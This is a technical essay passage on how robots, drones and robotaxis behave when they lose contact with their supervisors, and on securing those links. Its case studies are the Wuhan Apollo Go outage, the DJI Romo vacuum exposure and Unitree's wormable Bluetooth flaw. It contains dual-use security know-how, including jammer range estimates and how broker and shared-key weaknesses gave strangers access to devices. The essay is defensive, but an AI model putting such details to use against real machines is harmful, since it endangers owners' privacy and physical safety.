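A lease also helps the supervisor, which can send another robot across a silent robot's path once the lease has run out and the silent robot has had time to brake. The supervisor has to allow for differences between the two clocks, and it relies on the silent robot's timer and brakes working. The drawback is that a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second on a 10-second lease can travel 12 metres after losing contact before the lease runs out.

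### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout stops the machine soon after a real failure, but it also stops the machine whenever a few heartbeats happen to go missing. If each heartbeat is lost with probability p, independently of the others, and the machine stops after n misses in a row, the number of unnecessary stops per hour in a fleet is approximately

machines × heartbeats per hour × pⁿ

At 10 heartbeats a second, 1,000 machines receive 36 million an hour. With 1 per cent loss, the formula gives these results:

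| Misses before stopping | Time since last heartbeat | Unnecessary stops per hour | Distance travelled at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 36 | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.36 | 2.0 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.004 | 2.5 m |

Waiting for five misses instead of three cuts unnecessary stops from 36 an hour to about one every 12 days, but each machine travels one metre further before it responds to a real failure. A machine that brakes at 2 metres per second squared already needs 6.25 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, so the extra metre seems well worth accepting in most places.

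### Losses that come in bursts

This calculation assumes that heartbeats are lost independently of each other, but a steel rack, like the underpass described earlier, can block several in a row, and so can switching between Wi-Fi access points.

Suppose the overall loss is still 1 per cent, or 360,000 heartbeats an hour across the fleet, but the heartbeats are lost in bursts averaging five. That makes 72,000 bursts an hour. If each burst has an 80 per cent chance of continuing to the next heartbeat, the share of bursts that last at least n heartbeats is 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

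| Misses before stopping | Stops per hour, independent losses | Stops per hour, bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 46,000 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 29,500 |
| 35 | Practically none | 37 |

With a five-miss timeout, each machine would now stop about every two minutes. To bring the fleet back to about 36 stops an hour, each machine would have to wait for 35 misses, or 3.5 seconds. A machine moving at 5 metres per second travels 17.5 metres in that time. The burst pattern is invented, but it shows that an operator can't set a timeout from the loss rate alone and also has to measure how long the gaps last on the routes the machines use.

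A graded response recovers some of the lost safety. If the machine starts slowing to 1 metre per second after ten missed heartbeats and stops after 35, it travels 11.75 metres after the last heartbeat instead of 23.75. However, each machine then slows down about ten times an hour, usually for a moment.

Prediction can also compensate for some interruptions, but only on the link from the robot to its controller. Madushanka and colleagues included interrupted uplinks and changes of access point in their simulations. Their predictive controller can work out a command without the latest picture, but it cannot help a robot that is unable to receive the command.

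### Fallbacks for different machines

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and for many machines it is the right one. For others it is dangerous or impossible.

| Machine | Usual choice of fallback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Stop | It blocks an aisle or a fire exit |
| Delivery robot on a crossing | Finish crossing, then stop | The crossing is no longer clear |
| Robotaxi | Pull over, then stop | There is no free space at the roadside |
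| Multi-rotor drone | Hover, then return home or land | The battery runs low, or something stands in the way |
| Fixed-wing drone | Circle, then return home | It cannot hover, so it needs clear airspace |
| Household robot with a hot pan | Put the pan down, then stop | The nearest surface is unsuitable |

For road vehicles, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, the SAE J3016 term for the stable, stopped state that a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that the concept rests on the assumptions that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In one incident they survey, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over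 because of severe weather, as intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping on the spot. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). A fallback that involves movement needs working perception, but the perception software may have misclassified the event that triggered the fallback.

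The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls for a minimum standard that a stop has to meet. He wrote after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, during which Waymo cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the J3016 scale. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which, unlike level 3, does not need a person ready to take over.

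### Lost-link procedures for drones

Aviation authorities have dealt with this problem for longer, because a drone that loses contact cannot simply switch off its motors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines "lost link" in its glossary for pilots and controllers as a loss of the control link after which the aircraft carries out a predictable or planned manoeuvre. A drone with a transponder, a radio that identifies it to air traffic control, can send the code 7400 to announce the loss. Controllers can then clear the airspace along the planned route, even though they cannot command the drone.

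The FAA's rules for small drones require the pilot to ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason, but they do not specify how. The European Union's 2019 product rules require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If recovery fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground.

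With PX4, an open-source autopilot, the operator can choose in advance whether a drone hovers, returns, lands or cuts its motors when the data link fails. The drone can also hover for a few seconds first, in case the link recovers. A returning drone normally climbs to a preset height to clear obstacles and then flies home.

A choice made before take-off can become wrong during the flight. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second needs 200 seconds to return from 3 kilometres away in still air, but 600 seconds against a headwind of 10 metres per second. If its battery will last only 400 seconds, it should land somewhere else. The drone therefore needs onboard access to its position, an estimate of the wind and a list of safe landing places.

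Predictability would be the easiest part to transfer to cars. A robotaxi operator could tell traffic police in advance where its cars will go when they lose contact and how officers can move them.

### The Simplex architecture

A fallback has to work just after something else has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, a formal structure for such fallbacks. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A switching program checks the machine's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state that controller could not handle safely.

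The switch has to happen early enough. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, and the safety requirement is that the robot must not hit an obstacle ahead. The complex controller may stay in charge only if the distance to the obstacle is greater than

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

In this formula, v is the current speed, T is the time until the next check can take effect, a is the greatest acceleration the complex controller could command in that time, and b is the braking rate. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the braking distance after it. For a robot at 1.2 metres per second, with a and b both 1 metre per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, the switch must happen at 0.97 metres. Braking distance alone would be 0.72 metres.

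If the switching program instead ran at the remote supervisor's end of the link, with the 380-millisecond round trip that Motional reported, T would be 0.48 seconds and the required distance 2.1 metres. If the link failed, no distance would be enough. The switching program, the simple controller, the sensors they read and the power for the brakes must therefore stay on board. The switching program and simple controller should also run on a separate processor, so that a frozen main computer cannot disable them. The complex controller can be anywhere, because a missing command triggers the same handover as a dangerous one.

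As with a runtime monitor, the guarantee covers only the written requirement, so a robot may still stop in front of a fire exit. Pulling over is less disruptive than stopping in place but harder to guarantee, because a car has to recognise lanes, other vehicles and free space, and the software for this is far too complex to verify in the same way. One compromise is for the complex software to store a recent pull-over path while it is working properly. If it fails, the simple controller can follow that path and brake if anything enters it.

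A car that has lost only its network link does not need to stop in traffic, because its own driving software still works and could take it to a suitable place to stop. A fleet that uses this last resort in this situation has a poorly chosen fallback.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out in heavy traffic and called the police.

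One of them, Lu Guanggu, told his story to Wang (2026) for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed an active trip, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

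Another passenger had an easier time, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the later restart. The screen in his car displayed a message that the driving system had an abnormality and that staff would come within about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so he pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, told him there was a network fault and let him leave.

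The accounts of the cause come from people with very different access to the facts. The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers, and said they were still investigating. Customer service staff blamed the network, both to the passenger and, according to the motoring site EVMagz, to local media. They may have had internal information or just a standard answer for callers. In the earlier message on the passenger's screen, the stated cause was the driving system.

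Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, a breakdown in communication between the cars and the operator's central computers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Industry insiders quoted by the Chinese outlet The Paper thought a built-in safety response had stopped the cars. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) left open whether trouble in cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered it.

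A lost link is the most plausible of these explanations because it fits both the timing and the messages about the network. But a faulty update or a wrong command sent to many cars could also have stopped them at the same time. A July 2026 column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日*, presents the lost cloud connection as fact but gives no source.

Baidu disclosed almost nothing. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the findings would be made public. On 24 July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause. On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not explained what went wrong or what it had changed. Other operators therefore cannot check whether their fleets have the same fault.

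Whatever the cause, the fallback was inadequate. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. Rescue was also slow, and some passengers could not reach anyone who could tell them what was happening.

### The permit freeze and the new rules

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), another Bloomberg story, reported that later that month three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. It also reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Services that already had permits, such as those of Pony AI and WeRide, continued. The Bloomberg report relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China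 suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately confirm it.

The national review ended in late June, and by 24 July some cities were issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The freeze ended without a published explanation of the failure that caused it.

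China's first compulsory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, followed on 30 July and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The July column on 凤凰网 describes a clause in the draft submitted for approval requiring the on-board system to handle the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It may not leave this to remote staff. The clause directly addresses the suspected weakness in Wuhan. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that in February, before the outage, draft rules for level 3 cars already described a fallback that moves the car to a place where it does not hinder traffic.

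Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles to send staff to any immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). This deadline is much easier to meet for one broken-down car than for 100 at once.

International rules are less strict about where a car stops. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026). In comments on the reporting rules for such systems, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe location. A manufacturer might therefore have to report a car that failed to stop but not one that stopped in the fast lane.

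### Jamming

An attacker can cause a loss of contact by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the frequencies the link uses. None of the accounts of the Wuhan outage suggests jamming. Encryption and digital signatures do not prevent jamming, because the attacker does not need to read or forge messages.

A jammer can be much weaker than the transmitter it drowns out if it is closer to the machine. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance. The jammer's signal is therefore as strong as the genuine one at a distance of

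d × √(jammer power / transmitter power)

where d is the distance from the machine to the genuine transmitter. For a 20-watt mast 1 kilometre away and a jammer of 0.1 watts, this is about 71 metres. Buildings, directional antennas and the design of the radio can change the figure considerably, but a small device near a road can clearly affect the cars that pass it.

A machine can sometimes tell jamming from poor coverage. In a dead zone, its radio receives little energy, while near a jammer it receives a lot of energy but few valid packets. The machine can report suspected jamming when it reconnects, and the operator can send someone to look for the source.

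A jammer may block a drone's satellite navigation along with its control link. A drone that can no longer determine its position cannot fly home reliably. It may have to land where it is, or navigate with its cameras if it has software for that.

### Stopping or carrying on

Jamming makes it risky for a machine either to stop or to carry on when it loses contact. If it stops, anyone who blocks the link can stop it, as a thief might do to a delivery robot in a quiet street. If it carries on, its operator cannot stop it remotely when it malfunctions, and an attacker who has taken control of it can block the link to keep it running.

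Whether a machine should stop or continue when it loses contact depends on how much harm each could cause. A slow floor-cleaning robot in an empty shop can stop almost anywhere. An ambulance drone carrying blood may do more harm by aborting a flight its supervisor has already approved than by finishing it.

A simple model can guide the choice of timeout. Let c be the expected harm from each second of unsupervised operation, and S the expected harm from stopping at the present location. If the machine carries on for S/c seconds and then stops, its total expected harm is at most twice what it would have been had it known how long the outage would last. If contact returns before the deadline, carrying on was the best choice. If it does not, the expected harm is S from carrying on plus another S from stopping, whereas stopping immediately would have limited it to S.

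For example, an operator might judge that stopping in a live traffic lane is as harmful as 60 seconds of unsupervised driving, and that stopping next to an empty parking bay is only as harmful as 2 seconds. The operator would then set the timeouts to 60 seconds and 2 seconds. The twofold limit holds even if an attacker chooses the length of the outage, although the harm from repeated attacks adds up.

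The model's weak point is its assumption that c is known. But c is much higher for a machine that has begun to malfunction, which is when the supervisor most needs to stop it. The supervisor can partly remedy this by granting long leases to machines that behave normally and short ones to machines it doubts. A jammer then has to block the link for longer to stop a healthy machine, and a suspect machine stops soon after losing contact. This works only if the supervisor noticed the trouble before the link failed.

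Fallbacks can also allow for known gaps in coverage. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs 43 seconds to drive through a 600-metre tunnel, so if the tunnel has no coverage, a 3.5-second timeout would stop every car inside. The operator can set a longer timeout there, have the car confirm that the exit is clear before it enters, or choose another route. A map of these gaps can also mark places where a machine must not stop, such as level crossings and the road in front of fire stations.

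The European Union's rules for automated valet parking treat short disturbances similarly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows a car that only appears to leave its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error, to continue as soon as the system confirms that it is still inside. The regulation also requires that any outside information the car relies on remain available and secure during operation. This requirement is easier to meet in a car park with its own transmitters and a 30 km/h speed limit than across a city.

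A second link is the most obvious protection, and Smith asked whether Waymo's cars have one, through either other mobile networks or an alternative to them. If two links are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once 0.01 per cent of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, both are down about 0.2 per cent of the time, 20 times as much. Two mobile networks may share masts, cables and electricity supplies, and neither helps if the supervisor's own servers have failed.

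Heartbeats and stop orders are tiny, so a second link that carries only those can run at 100 bits a second instead of the 2 million that a video stream might need. At the same transmitter power, the receiver then collects 20,000 times as much energy for each bit. If the radio spreads the slow signal over the same range of frequencies as the video, a jammer needs about 20,000 times the power to do the same damage, which in the earlier example means 2 kilowatts instead of 0.1 watts. The disadvantage is that a 100-bit heartbeat takes a second to send, so the watchdog has to wait several seconds before treating the link as failed.

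## Protecting the link and deciding who may command

An attacker who can read the link can watch a household through a robot's camera, and one who can send messages that the robot accepts as genuine can move it. A jammer can only cut the robot off. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a 50-kilogram four-legged robot walking at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone severely.

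### Where an attacker can reach the link

| Attacker's position | What the attacker may be able to do | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Within radio range | Listen to Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals, or imitate them | Encryption and authentication, and switching off unused radios |
| On the same local network | Contact the robot directly, for example from an infected office computer | A separate network for robots, and authentication of every connection |
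| Anywhere on the internet | Log in to the operator's servers with a stolen account or an ordinary customer's account | Authorisation of every request |
| In possession of a stolen machine | Copy keys and software from its memory | A different key in each machine, stored in a protected chip |

Robots are often easier to approach than other computers. *SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), points out that these machines work in hospitals and public places, where strangers can walk up to them.

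A message may also pass through several of these places. Sabouri warns that authentication in one layer of the connection does not automatically extend to the next. For instance, a mobile network authenticates the SIM card in a delivery robot, but the message broker cannot identify from this which program on the robot is sending. The robot and the supervisor therefore need protection that works over any network between them.

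### A protected exchange, step by step

Suppose a remote supervisor wants a delivery robot to unlock its lid. The preparation starts in the factory, where a protected chip in the robot generates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. The public key goes into a certificate, a short file that also contains the robot's serial number and the manufacturer's digital signature. Anyone can read the certificate, but only the chip can produce signatures that match it, so a stranger cannot pass off a laptop as this robot. This requires an extra chip and an extra production step.

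When the robot connects, it and the supervisor exchange certificates, and each signs data that includes new random numbers. A correct signature on new data proves that the sender holds the private key and is not replaying an old login. In a connection to a website, usually only the server is authenticated this way, but a robot and its supervisor each act on what the other sends, so both have to prove their identity.

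During the same exchange, the two ends agree on a secret key for this session without sending it. One method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, starts from two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. The robot picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ divided by p. The supervisor picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of gᵇ divided by p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ.

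With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the robot sends 4 and the supervisor sends 10. The robot calculates 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18 when divided by 23. The supervisor calculates 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18. An eavesdropper who sees 4 and 10 can find the secrets a and b by trial because the numbers are small. For numbers hundreds of digits long, no published method can find them in practical time on an ordinary computer. The signatures are still necessary because without them an attacker in the middle could carry out one exchange with the robot and another with the supervisor.

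The usual protocol for this is Transport Layer Security (TLS). Starting a session with the current version, TLS 1.3, takes two network round trips, one to open the TCP connection and one to set up TLS. With the 380-millisecond round trip Motional reported, the robot would wait 760 milliseconds before sending its first message. The cryptographic calculations take a few milliseconds on a processor like those in phones, but can take hundreds on the smallest microcontrollers. Robots therefore normally keep a session open. TLS 1.3 can also resume an old session and send data at once, but it does not fully protect this early data against replay, so an order to unlock the lid should not be sent this way.

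The supervisor now encrypts the order with the session key. A listener can no longer read it but can still see the size and timing of the messages, and a sudden stream of large ones may reveal that the robot has started sending video. Encryption alone also does not stop tampering. With some common methods, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted one. If 0 means "lock" and 1 means "unlock", an attacker who knows where that bit is can reverse the order without knowing the key.

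A message authentication code prevents this. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recalculates it and checks that the two match. Anyone can calculate a checksum, but an attacker without the key can only guess the tag. A guess at an n-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 66 seconds on average to forge a 16-bit tag and about 8,900 years to forge a 48-bit one. TLS commonly uses 128-bit tags.

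A recorded order still has a valid tag when it is resent, so the sender also numbers each message and includes the number when calculating the tag. The robot rejects any number it has already accepted. The numbers may start again after a restart, but the new session has a new key, so the robot also rejects orders recorded in an earlier session.

An attacker can block a genuine order and deliver it ten minutes later, and numbering does not prevent this because the robot has never seen that number. Giving each order an expiry time does prevent it, if the clocks agree. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, so the clock of a robot that has been in storage for a month may be 50 seconds out. To avoid depending on matching clocks, the robot can send the supervisor a random number and accept only an order that includes this number and arrives within,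 say, 2 seconds. This adds one round trip.

At this point, the robot has verified who sent the order and that the order is recent and unaltered. The robot, or the server that forwards the order, still has to decide whether this sender may unlock this lid. Looking up a permission takes very little time, but somebody has to write the permissions and keep them up to date.

Protecting messages adds little data and takes little processing time. Encryption and a tag under TLS 1.3 typically add 22 bytes to a message, which is 11 per cent for a 200-byte position report and 1 per cent for a 2,100-byte state message. A processor with built-in encryption instructions can handle more than a gigabit per second, so a video stream of 2 megabits per second would occupy it for at most 0.2 per cent of the time. On a very slow backup link of 100 bits per second, however, a 128-bit tag alone would take 1.28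 seconds to send, so a designer might choose a 48-bit tag, which takes 0.48 seconds.

### ROS 2 and MAVLink

ROS 2 can apply most of these steps. The messaging standard it normally uses, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), has a security extension that gives programs certificates and encrypts and authenticates their messages. A signed permissions file lists the topics a program may read or publish to, so a camera program could be allowed to publish pictures but not to send commands to the wheels.

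These protections are off by default. Without them, a program that can join the robot's network can generally read and publish to the robot's topics. Even after an engineer switches security on, the default "permissive" setting lets a program without the necessary files start unprotected, while the stricter "enforce" setting prevents it from starting. An operator who relies on the protection therefore has to choose "enforce" and check that it is active on each robot.

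MAVLink is a compact message protocol that connects many small drones to their ground stations, including drones that run the PX4 autopilot. Its second version offers message signing, which is a message authentication code computed with a 32-byte secret that the drone and ground station share. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message for a link number, a timestamp and a 48-bit tag. The receiver rejects a signed message if its timestamp is older than the last one accepted from the same source. A signed heartbeat is 34 bytes instead of 21, but still takes only about 5 milliseconds to send over a 57.6-kilobit-per-second radio.

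Signing is optional and does nothing until someone has loaded a key. It does not encrypt messages, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver can read the drone's position unless the radio encrypts the link. Everyone who holds the shared key can issue the same commands, so a technician's tablet that needs the key only to adjust the camera could also order the drone to land.

Convenience is a likely reason for these defaults. Engineers can connect a new robot or drone in minutes if nobody has to create and distribute keys, and a lost key can leave a machine unreachable. But the same settings can easily stay in place when a prototype becomes a product.

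Research on robots supports the concern, although it documents weaknesses more than how many operators switch the protections on. Researchers have repeatedly shown that unauthorised commands are possible. About a third of the 89 studies that Surve and colleagues reviewed deal with the security of ROS or DDS, and one assessment they cite found 114 security problems across 15 robotic platforms. They also scored three humanoid robots against 39 known attacks and 35 defences, with results from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent.

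Sabouri rated the maturity of defences for remotely operated four-legged robots on a nine-point scale, where 9 means proven in real use. Protections for communication scored 7 to 9, while defences against the deception of sensors and operators scored only 3 to 5. A manufacturer that leaves its link unprotected therefore cannot argue that the technology is not ready.

### The DJI Romo vacuums

A system can carry out almost every step of the exchange and still fail at the last one. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI. With the help of an AI coding tool, he worked out how DJI's phone app communicated with the company's servers and extracted his own token, the credential that proves an owner's right to use a device. When his program used the token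 to connect, about 7,000 vacuums responded.

Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of a Verge report, describes a live demonstration on 10 February. Every three seconds, the vacuums sent messages containing their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. He had access to over 10,000 devices in total, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

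The reporter then gave him the serial number of a vacuum that a colleague was reviewing. The laptop correctly showed that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

The reporter did not see Azdoufal drive a stranger's vacuum or look through its camera, because DJI had already blocked that access. Azdoufal said he had been able to do both earlier and had tested it with a friend. In the demonstration, he opened his own vacuum's video without entering its security PIN. The evidence for remote control is therefore mainly his own account, although the evidence for exposed telemetry is direct. DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video.

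The fault lay in DJI's message broker, which, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), did not restrict which topics a logged-in client could read. MQTT lets a client subscribe to many topics with a single request, which is useful for a fleet supervisor. Here, an owner could use such a request to receive everyone's messages.

| Protection | Question it answers | What happened with the Romo |
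|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Can an outsider read the message on its way? | DJI says the vacuums always used TLS, and nobody had to break it |
| Authentication | Who is connecting? | Azdoufal's token was genuine |
| Authorisation | May this person read from or command this vacuum? | The broker did not check |

DJI correctly stressed that this "was not a transmission encryption issue", but transmission encryption does not control who receives a message. TLS protects a message between the vacuum and the broker. The broker decrypts it and then encrypts it again for each subscriber, so a subscriber who should not receive it still gets a readable copy.

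The broker lacked a simple access rule. When a client connects, the broker should look up which vacuums belong to that client and permit only those vacuums' topics. A tester can easily check for the fault by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's vacuum. The Romo had this fault despite already holding three security certifications, according to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, so a buyer could not have inferred from them that access to the servers was safe.

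The server or the vacuum has to check who may send commands, because an attacker can replace the phone app. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* describes an earlier fault in vacuums from another company, Ecovacs, in which only the app checked the PIN, so anyone who used a different program could avoid the check.

A second check in the vacuum itself would limit the damage from a mistake at the broker. The vacuum could accept movement commands only with a signature from its owner's phone, and could encrypt video so that only that phone can read it. The encryption would also address a complaint by Azdoufal and the security researcher Kevin Finisterre, who told The Verge that encrypting data on its way to a server does not stop people with access to the server from reading it. But an owner who loses the phone may also lose access to the vacuum, and DJI's servers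 could no longer process the video for other functions.

### DJI's account and repairs

DJI says it found the fault during a routine review in late January and that two independent researchers reported it later. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. The company released a first fix on 8 February, but it missed some servers, which a second update covered on 10 February. Owners did not have to do anything.

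On the day of the second update, about half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the issue the previous week, but thousands of vacuums were still sending their data to Azdoufal's laptop. By the next morning, he could not reach any of them, including his own. For an operator with many servers, the lesson is to retest every server after a repair, because one unrepaired server can leave the whole fleet exposed.

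The company found no evidence of misuse. It attributed nearly all the unusual activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Outsiders cannot verify this without the server records.

Two problems remained after the February updates, according to DroneXL. One was the missing PIN check for an owner's own video, and The Verge withheld the details of the other because it was more serious. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reported in March that DJI had fixed the PIN problem by late February and promised a wider upgrade within a month. DJI also agreed to pay Azdoufal 30,000 dollars for one of his discoveries, though DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) notes that the company did not specify which.

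### Shared secrets in Unitree's robots

DJI's servers could distinguish one owner from another, but a fault in robots from the Chinese company Unitree undermined authentication itself. Finisterre and another researcher, Andreas Makris, published the fault in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that it affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

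The robots use Bluetooth when an owner first connects them to Wi-Fi. They encrypted these setup messages with the same built-in keys across the product line, so anyone who learned the keys from one robot could pass as an authorised user of another. The setup software also did not check the data it received, and it ran with full rights over the robot. Together, these faults let a person within Bluetooth range take complete control.

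They also allowed the attack to spread without the internet, because an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them. Makris and Finisterre called the fault "wormable", meaning that it lets malicious software spread by itself. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack method for a commercial humanoid.

A small calculation shows the danger of a shared secret. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone extracts its key. If every robot has its own key, the company should expect one compromised robot a year. If they all share one key, the probability that someone extracts it within a year is

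1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

In that case, all 10,000 are exposed. Separate keys are feasible. Sabouri notes that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own. But separate keys alone would not have protected Unitree's robots, because the setup software would still have trusted whatever an authenticated user sent.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published after the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them "in the near future". As an interim measure, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Isolation lets fewer people reach a robot, but it also cuts off a supervisor outside the building.

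Telemetry was a separate problem. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches took apart a Unitree G1, examined its software and recorded its network traffic. He found persistent connections that sent detailed data about the robot's state to outside servers without notifying users or asking for their explicit consent. He reported that the data included sound, pictures, spatial information and the state of the motors. IEEE Spectrum wrote only that they could include sound and pictures. Mayoral-Vilches sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he also credited Unitree with some sophisticated defences.

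He found that another unchanging key protected the robot's configuration files. Anyone who discovered it could decrypt the files without access to the running robot.

Encrypted telemetry can still include pictures that the owner never agreed to send. Owners need to know what data the robot sends, who receives it and how to turn off any telemetry that the service does not need. Unitree's statement, as quoted by IEEE Spectrum, mentioned "network-related issues" but did not specify whether these included the telemetry.

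### Replacing keys during a machine's life

A warehouse robot may work for ten years or more, and in that time keys leak, staff leave and owners sell their machines. Designers limit the damage by giving keys and certificates different lifetimes. A session key may last for hours, while a certificate for everyday connections may last for days or months. The identity key in the protected chip normally lasts as long as the robot, which uses it mainly to obtain new certificates.

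New session keys also protect old recordings. The robot and the supervisor delete the secret numbers used in each key exchange, so a thief who later extracts the identity key cannot use it to decrypt last year's video. This property, called forward secrecy, does not help if someone breaks the key exchange itself.

If a machine goes missing, the operator can immediately block its identity at the broker. Other servers may not learn of the block, so short-lived certificates are a second way to limit the machine's access. With seven-day certificates, a stolen robot loses access everywhere within a week, provided that the certificate server refuses to renew its certificate. If each robot in a fleet of 3,000 renews every three and a half days, the server issues about 860 certificates a day.

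The disadvantage is that the fleet now depends on the certificate server. If the server is down for more than three and a half days, the robots that were about to renew when it failed start to lose access. Certificates with shorter lifetimes reduce the time a thief has, but also the time the operator has for repairs. A robot that returns after a year in storage will have an expired certificate and must prove its identity with the key in the chip, over a connection that permits only renewal.

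When a robot is sold, it can keep its identity, but the previous owner's permissions must end. A factory reset is not enough if the manufacturer's server still lists the previous owner, who could then use the robot to watch the new owner's home.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every key that depends on it, whereas a leak may expose only one key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that now secure internet traffic. Because these flaws are mathematical, a corrected implementation of the same algorithm would not remove them.

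The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those standards contain newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, which could in principle solve the mathematical problem behind Diffie–Hellman. Both companies had informed the government and brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

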